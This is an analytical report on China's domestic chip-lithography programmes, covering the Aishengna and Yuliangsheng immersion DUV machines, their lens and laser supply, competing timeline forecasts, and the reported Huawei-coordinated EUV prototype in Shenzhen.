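Yuliangsheng seems to have moved faster. It is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a Shenzhen chip-equipment maker that the Financial Times has linked closely to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation. In September 2025, two anonymous sources told the Financial Times that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was testing Yuliangsheng's machine. *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit* (Ma, 2025) relayed the report in the state-run China Daily. The Financial Times compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which first shipped in 2009, and gave 2027 as the target for production use. Yuliangsheng may have delivered three machines by the end of 2025, but this is unconfirmed.

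On 27 July 2026, The Information reported the start of regular production in *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. According to its two anonymous sources, a state-backed company in Shanghai planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The first customers would be SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

Reuters then named the company as Aishengna in a report published by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The name comes from a single anonymous source, who also said that Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Company records support part of this account. They show that Aishengna was established in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) from two state-owned shareholders.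 Together with recruitment records, they also show that it has the same Shanghai address as Yuliangsheng. SMEE was still exhibiting its own machines in November, so it had evidently not handed over its whole lithography business.

Reports disagree on whether Aishengna had delivered any machines by late July 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had delivered its first five, but Reuters had written a day earlier that deliveries were still to come and that the machine needed more testing. In September the Financial Times gave a target of 12 machines by the end of 2026, but for Yuliangsheng. The two figures might be compatible, since the 12 could include prototypes that the count of five leaves out. If five machines had left the factory by late July, 12 by December would also be plausible.

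By September SMIC had bought some of Yuliangsheng's machines and was testing them, and Huawei was also testing them on its own production lines, according to TrendForce's summary of the Financial Times report. Engineers were trying the machines on simpler chips than the AI processors they are ultimately meant to make, and SMIC still relied on ASML for production. In August, Tom's Hardware found no published throughput or overlay figures.

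Five machines are about 4% of the 130 immersion systems that ASML expects to ship in 2026. Imports are a better measure of China's own needs. The country bought about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year, so 20 domestic machines in 2027 would be substantial if they worked as well as the imported ones. Whether Aishengna can build 20 depends partly on foreign suppliers. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and supplier delays have held down output in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

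### German lenses in a Chinese machine

The Financial Times also reported in September that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss told the newspaper that it sells lithography optics only to ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). The newspaper's sources thought such lenses could have come from China's secondary market. Both the report and Zeiss's statement can be true if someone is taking the lenses out of ASML machines or buying spares that ASML had already supplied.

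Lenses obtained this way would add little to China's capacity, because taking one from a working ASML scanner puts that scanner out of use. Reusing a lens can make sense for a prototype, or when the original scanner has broken down, but it is a poor way to build 20 machines a year. According to TrendForce's version of the report, though, only some of Yuliangsheng's prototypes rely on foreign lenses and light sources, so others may contain Chinese ones.

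With a Zeiss lens, SMIC's tests don't show how well China can make lenses, but they are still useful for checking the stages, the alignment, the software and the handling of the water, which has to stay free of bubbles while the wafer moves quickly beneath it.

李 and colleagues call the immersion lens the hardest optical part of an exposure system to design. The usual materials at 193 nm, fused silica and calcium fluoride, bend light rather weakly, so designers have to use many elements. For an NA of 1.35 they also add curved mirrors, because a lens without mirrors would become too long and too wide. A concave mirror focuses light as a converging lens does but curves the image field the opposite way, so the two curvatures can cancel. The 2022 design by 李 and colleagues has a calculated wavefront error below 0.75 nm and a distortion (how far image points land from their correct positions)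 below 0.2 nm.

They give no such figures for a finished Chinese immersion lens, but they do for a dry one, the Epolith A075 of 2017, which has an NA of 0.75, an average wavefront error below 4 nm and an average distortion below 5.7 nm. An error of 4 nm is one forty-eighth of the wavelength, well within the diffraction limit. The distortion would be a bigger problem in advanced production, since it is more than twice the overlay error of ASML's flagship. If one machine prints every layer, its distortion repeats from layer to layer and largely cancels, but a factory that uses a few Chinese machines among many ASML ones loses most of this cancellation.

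The date of this lens is puzzling because SMEE had described a prototype with the same NA six years earlier. If the Epolith A075 was the first Chinese lens of its kind, the 2011 prototype probably used a foreign lens. But 李 and colleagues may mean only that this lens was the first of its model.

They do not name its maker. CIOMP is a plausible candidate, because its researchers were working on DUV lithography optics with money from a national major project, the category to which the 02 Project belongs. *深紫外光刻光学薄膜*, a 2015 paper by 张, 才 and 时 of CIOMP, reviews how to coat such lenses. Bare fused silica reflects almost 5% of 193 nm light at each surface, so a lens with 20 uncoated elements, and therefore 40 surfaces, would transmit only about 14% of the light. Coatings prevent this loss, but they must be even across large curved surfaces, must not distort the glass, and must survive contamination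 and years of laser pulses. The paper discusses all of these problems. It is good evidence that CIOMP had expertise in this step of lens-making, but not that it delivered a lens.

CIOMP's role in the current immersion machines is also unconfirmed. TrendForce names one lens company among Huawei's investments, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which the crystal producer Castech spun off in 2022. TrendForce doesn't mention CIOMP or the two optics companies linked to the institute, Guowang Optics and Guoke Precision.

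The laser is a second weak point. Gigaphoton of Japan and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for DUV light sources. The leading Chinese developer, Beijing RSLaser, has reportedly supplied lasers for SMEE's older machines. According to the East Money post, the laser in the 28 nm machine is also RSLaser's.

### Forecasts and the July reports

AI Futures Project's mid-2030s forecast for Chinese immersion DUV refers to when Chinese machines capable of making 7 nm chips enter large-scale commercial use. ChinaTechNews compared the forecast, then a month old, with the July news, but the July reports described a much earlier stage, with a handful of machines that still needed testing. The headline of James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, was also imprecise, giving the latest year in the forecast's range as the date for a first viable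 machine.

AI Futures Project used two methods, both based on ASML's history:

- The industry took 30 years to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to 7 nm production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2018, or 27 years from ASML's first commercial DUV machine. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Adding 27 to its first 248 nm machine in 2011 gives 2038.
- Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembles ASML's machines of 2007. From there ASML took 8 years to build a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC's production followed 3 years later. That gives 2033 to 2036.

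Both midpoints are around 2035. AI Futures Project presents these dates as base rates to adjust for how China's case differs. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked and can take foreign machines apart, but their suppliers are weaker than ASML's were.

The second method is sensitive to the choice of 2007. The Financial Times' comparison with the NXT:1950i, from 2009, would move the range to 2031 to 2034. The bank UBS thinks China is about where ASML was in 2004, which by the same arithmetic, counted from 2026, gives 2037 to 2040. Yet UBS expects Chinese immersion machines to reach high-volume production within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Part of the difference is that UBS is forecasting production of the machines, not of 7 nm chips made with them. Still, ASML took five years to get from its first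 immersion machine in 2004 to the NXT:1950i, so UBS seems to expect China to move at least as fast.

After the July reports, JP Morgan's analysts distinguished a handful of machines from machines fit for high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. Only chipmakers can provide that production experience, and until recently they refused to. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its factory. SMIC has now done so, and it has good reason to continue. Export controls limit what it can buy from ASML, and according to Tom's Hardware, chipmakers have had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers since the end of 2025. This is probably the best argument for a date earlier than 2035, provided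 that someone in China can also make the lenses.

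## Who directs the work, and what is known of the Shenzhen EUV prototype?

From 2008 to 2017, the 02 Project paid for an open research consortium on EUV lithography, led by CIOMP. According to Reuters, a secret government programme has since built a prototype machine in Shenzhen, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. CIOMP reportedly worked on that machine too. The consortium published papers and went through an official review, whereas nearly everything known about the Shenzhen programme comes from a few anonymous people.

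### The 02 Project's consortium

The 02 Project treated EUV as early research towards machines for the 32 to 22 nm chip generations. CIOMP had six named partners. Three of them belong, like CIOMP, to the Chinese Academy of Sciences: SIOM, the Institute of Optics and Electronics and the Institute of Microelectronics. The other three were Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology.

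The table lists what each institution was working on, according to Li Yanqiu's 2013 survey and Wang's 2015 survey. The last three institutions are not among the consortium's named members.

| Institution | Work on EUV |
|---|---|
| CIOMP | Two-mirror imaging systems, mirror testing, reflective coatings |
| SIOM | Laser-driven tin source, wavefront measurement, mask simulation |
| Institute of Microelectronics | Masks with features below 100 nm |
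| Beijing Institute of Technology | Design of four-, six- and eight-mirror optics and of illuminators, wavefront measurement, simulation |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Xenon discharge source and its power supply |
| Huazhong University | Tin-droplet source, collector mirrors, plasma debris |
| Institute of Chemistry | Resist for lines of 30 to 32 nm |
| Tsinghua University | Magnetically levitated stage |
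| National University of Defense Technology | Mirror polishing |

The 02 Project paid for only part of this work. Li Yanqiu reports that national major-project money funded the resist and Beijing Institute of Technology's designs and measurements. The National Natural Science Foundation supported CIOMP's early two-mirror system, and a Shanghai programme supported a 2008 experiment at SIOM with lasers and tin. Neither survey mentions the Institute of Optics and Electronics, so its share of the work is unclear.

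None of the consortium's seven members made chips or sold complete lithography machines, so it could meet its goals, as it did with the 2017 test optics, without anyone fitting the parts into a scanner. At the acceptance meeting that year, the 02 Project's chief technical officer, Ye Tianchun, urged researchers to concentrate on what industry would need. Ye also directed the Institute of Microelectronics, so the project's leadership was not independent of the groups it funded. CIOMP's director, Jia Ping, asked the state for continuous and stable support.

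### Beijing's strategy and Huawei's role

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a six-year government push for self-sufficiency in chips, which would have started around 2019. State media have identified Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi Jinping, as the leader of the national semiconductor strategy, which Reuters says includes the Shenzhen project. Ding heads the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, but the Party created the commission only in 2023, so it cannot have started the push.

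Reuters reports that the government runs the project. According to three anonymous people, Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. One person says that Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. Neither Huawei nor the government responded to Reuters. It is unclear who sets the budgets or makes technical choices, such as which light source to pursue.

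The Financial Times report of September 2026 gives a similar picture for DUV. According to Stanciuc's summary, Huawei invests in companies that supply lithography equipment and helps them get their machines into chip factories. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, said on the record that Huawei was "playing a project management role in China's DUV push". The report is not direct evidence that Huawei does the same for EUV, although it could easily do so.

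Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, which spun off Yuliangsheng, but it could fund and coordinate suppliers without owning them. SiCarrier also has an EUV effort, which the Financial Times' sources said in September 2025 was still at an early stage, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025). By then the Shenzhen prototype had supposedly existed for months. Either SiCarrier's effort was separate, or these sources thought the same machine was less advanced.

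### What insiders say about the prototype

Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team of former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced EUV systems are about the size of a school bus. After failing to build a machine as small as ASML's, the team made it many times larger to get more power. As of December 2025, the prototype was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip.

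ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. The team reportedly salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates get a bonus for every component they reassemble. Two sources also mention export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. These presumably come from older types of scanner, since only ASML sells EUV machines. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

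Public records support some of this. Reuters found that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025, which confirms that a market exists, but not that the project bought from it. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports, however, that a June 2026 rumour of a complete ASML EUV machine in China met with ridicule.

The claim about CIOMP comes from one person, who told Reuters that the institute's breakthrough in integrating EUV light into the prototype's optical system allowed the machine to start operating, though the optics still need significant refinement. Both main sources say the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss. CIOMP did not respond to Reuters. In March 2025, around the time the prototype reportedly began to work, the institute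 advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates and research grants of up to 4 million yuan (about $560,000).

"Integrating" the light could mean anything from guiding a beam into the illuminator to forming an image on a wafer. Reuters gives no figures for the number of mirrors, the NA, the wavefront error or the power. On the loosest reading, the achievement would not be new, because CIOMP's 2002 device already sent EUV light via a mask and two mirrors onto resist. Optics that could print across a scanner's full 26 mm slit would be a major advance, but none of the sources says that the prototype's optics can.

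Some specialists were unimpressed. In *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, an editorial in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, van Gerven (2025) found even the word "prototype" generous for a factory-sized machine that had only produced EUV light. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) treated the news as about a light source and called reliable EUV light a difficult first step. The machine is more than that if the person who described CIOMP's role is right. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that progress would be meaningful if the light source had enough power, was reliable and didn't cause too much contamination.

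The type of light source in the prototype is unknown. Reuters describes lasers hitting molten tin 50,000 times a second, but it cites Zeiss' website for this, so the description is not evidence about the Chinese machine. Laser-produced plasma (LPP) is the best guess, but only because the team was copying ASML. Reuters names Lin Nan as a recruit in China's wider drive to hire semiconductor experts from abroad but does not say that Lin worked in Shenzhen, and Asia Times found no public evidence linking Lin to the project there.

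The official response neither confirmed nor denied the machine. Two days after the Reuters report, the state-aligned Global Times published a commentary saying that Reuters had no need to be anxious about China's technological progress. According to Asia Times, the commentary criticised the reliance on unnamed sources and argued that export controls had spurred Chinese innovation, but did not deny that a secret EUV laboratory existed. The response is weak evidence either way, because a state newspaper is unlikely to confirm a classified project and Beijing has little reason to deny one that makes export controls look futile.

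### The machine in Dongguan

According to an earlier story, there was an EUV machine in Dongguan, next to Shenzhen. On 7 and 8 March 2025, two X users posted the same photograph, supposedly of an interferometer for a Huawei EUV system. All About Industries calls the story an unconfirmed rumour. It reports that the Chinese text on the instrument named CIOMP and described the instrument as an interferometer for an EUV objective and its alignment. One of the users claimed that Huawei was testing a machine with an LDP source in Dongguan, with trial production due in the third quarter of 2025 and mass production in 2026.

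The story spread quickly, but the wider coverage added little evidence. TrendForce's *China's Homegrown EUV Machines Rumored for Q3 Trial Production* (2025) took the story from the website TechPowerUp and traced it to the same X accounts. According to Asia Times, Chinese media added that Harbin Institute of Technology was handling the light source, CIOMP the optics and SMEE the integration. Huawei and SiCarrier were said to be coordinating more than 3,000 researchers.

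If the photograph is genuine, it suggests that CIOMP built an instrument for testing and aligning EUV optics. This is plausible, and it matters because measurement was one of the institute's weak points in the mid-2010s. But a picture of an interferometer cannot show that a scanner exists or which light source it uses. An informed outsider could also have guessed the division of labour, since CIOMP and Harbin had both belonged to the 02 consortium and SMEE was the best-known Chinese integrator.

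Analysts were cautious at the time. eeNews Europe's *China developed EUV lithography could trial in 2025* noted that China could be years behind because it still had to combine the subsystems and develop masks, resists and pellicles (thin films that protect the mask). Hutcheson (2025), in *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, wondered whether the excitement would fade once people saw that the new ideas relied on Western technology.

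Nothing published shows that the Dongguan and Shenzhen machines are the same. Both accounts involve Huawei, CIOMP's optics and early 2025, and the two cities are neighbours. But Reuters describes former ASML engineers copying ASML's machine and mentions neither Harbin nor SMEE, while the posts on X describe an LDP source, a type that ASML had abandoned. The posts could be a garbled leak about the Shenzhen programme, or they could concern a second machine in the same programme. Either way, they are not good evidence that the Shenzhen prototype has a Harbin source.

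### Richard Yu's remarks and the forecasts

Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, spoke about EUV while taking questions from international journalists on 29 September 2026, and Huawei posted a summary on X on 6 October. In the Chinese text given by IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026), Yu called EUV equipment key to making advanced chips and said "中国目前正在研发这些设备" ("China is currently developing this equipment"). He said the country still relies on DUV for now.

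*Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, is slightly less enthusiastic. It quotes Yu as calling EUV "valuable" and paraphrases him as saying that Chinese manufacturers are still working towards it. Both versions imply that China's advanced chip production did not yet depend on EUV, which makes the Dongguan date for mass production look wrong. Neither mentions Shenzhen, a date or Huawei's part in the work. The remarks are consistent with either a prototype that was close to making chips or one that had barely progressed since December 2025.

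Published dates for Chinese EUV range from 2026 to the 2040s, partly because they refer to different milestones. Nvidia's chief executive is among the optimists, according to Tom's Hardware (*Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*). Nvidia has an interest in this view, since export controls restrict its sales to China. The last row of the table is based on ASML's history. ASML told Reuters that it had a working prototype in 2001 and the first commercial chips followed 18 years later, in 2019.

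| Who gives the date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X, in TrendForce | Mass production with the Dongguan machine | 2026 |
| Government target, in Reuters | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, in Reuters | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 |
| Jensen Huang, in Tom's Hardware | China's own advanced lithography tools | 2030 |
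| Langdao Silex, in Li | Mass production of its EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Korean experts, in Jo | A viable EUV machine | after 2036 |
| ASML's pace, counted from 2025 | Commercial chips made with EUV | about 2043 |

The insiders' date of 2030 is compatible with the Korean experts' doubts about the next decade, because making a few working chips is much easier than building a machine fit for a factory. ASML took ten years to get from its 2001 prototype to the NXE:3100, and eight more to reach commercial chips.

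China could be faster because, as Koch pointed out, its engineers are not starting from zero now that commercial EUV exists. Some have also worked on ASML's machines. But ASML had Zeiss to make its optics. The 2028 target looks unlikely unless China's optics have improved greatly since Reuters' sources described them.

### Does central direction help?

One argument for a centrally directed programme is that it can pay for several approaches at once. Asia Times describes teams under Lin Nan and Harbin's Zhao Yongpeng working on EUV sources in parallel, and Tsinghua is pursuing a storage ring. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three had an independent 30% chance of producing a good enough source. The chance that at least one succeeds would then be

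1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

But the machine also needs good enough mirrors. If the chance of getting them were 50%, the chance of having both the light source and the mirrors would be 33%, and adding more teams to work on the source could never raise it above 50%. Other Chinese groups design and polish EUV optics, but only CIOMP has published results from complete projection optics. Parallel teams therefore help least with the optics, which insiders call the main reason the prototype lags behind.

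Parallel work also ties up scarce engineers. SMEE and Yuliangsheng developed immersion machines separately before Aishengna reportedly absorbed teams from both. If that account is right, someone in authority may have decided that the duplication was no longer justified.

Huawei's main contribution may be demand. In *Huawei Highlights Continuous Innovation, Securing Competitive Edge Through Technological Breakthroughs* (2026), a press release from Media OutReach Newswire, Yu said that China's capacity for advanced chips could not meet fast-growing demand, and that Huawei's phones and Ascend AI chips compete for that capacity. According to AsiaOne, Huawei's newest phone chip stacks layers of circuits to get around the limits of DUV, and stacking uses more wafers. Huawei therefore badly needs more and better lithography machines, and it can be the large customer willing to try unproven equipment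 that the 02 consortium never had. Lin Qingyuan made a similar argument for DUV, saying that a prototype achieves nothing until thousands of vendors and customers move together. For EUV, Huawei's demand will matter mostly once a machine prints well enough to test in a factory.

Secrecy protects the project's supply of foreign parts, but it makes the engineering harder. Reuters reports that some recruits in Shenzhen work under false names and that Huawei keeps its teams apart so that they don't know what the others are doing. The parts of a scanner depend closely on one another, so a change of laser can leave the optics team with more heat to correct for. Managers can pass specifications back and forth, but engineers who cannot talk freely will probably find some mismatches only when they assemble the machine. Secrecy also prevents the kind of outside checking that CIOMP's 2002 paper allowed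 by reporting how far the mirrors had missed their targets.

Asia Times says that inefficiency and corruption scandals in the semiconductor sector have weakened parts of the lithography effort. It names no cases, so the damage to EUV work is hard to judge.

Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed projects in China are under pressure to show results, and that publicising a prototype can attract funding even when the equipment is far from commercial use. Ahn Jin-ho suspects the publicity is also meant to persuade Washington and its allies that export restrictions are pointless. Ahn recalled the excitement a few years ago about a Chinese 193 nm machine, but had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

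Both were discussing announcements like the one from Langdao Silex, which was looking for customers. The Shenzhen team has announced nothing, so any pressure on it comes from the officials above it. The government's 2028 target differs by two years from the insiders' own estimate, which suggests that the engineers did not choose it.
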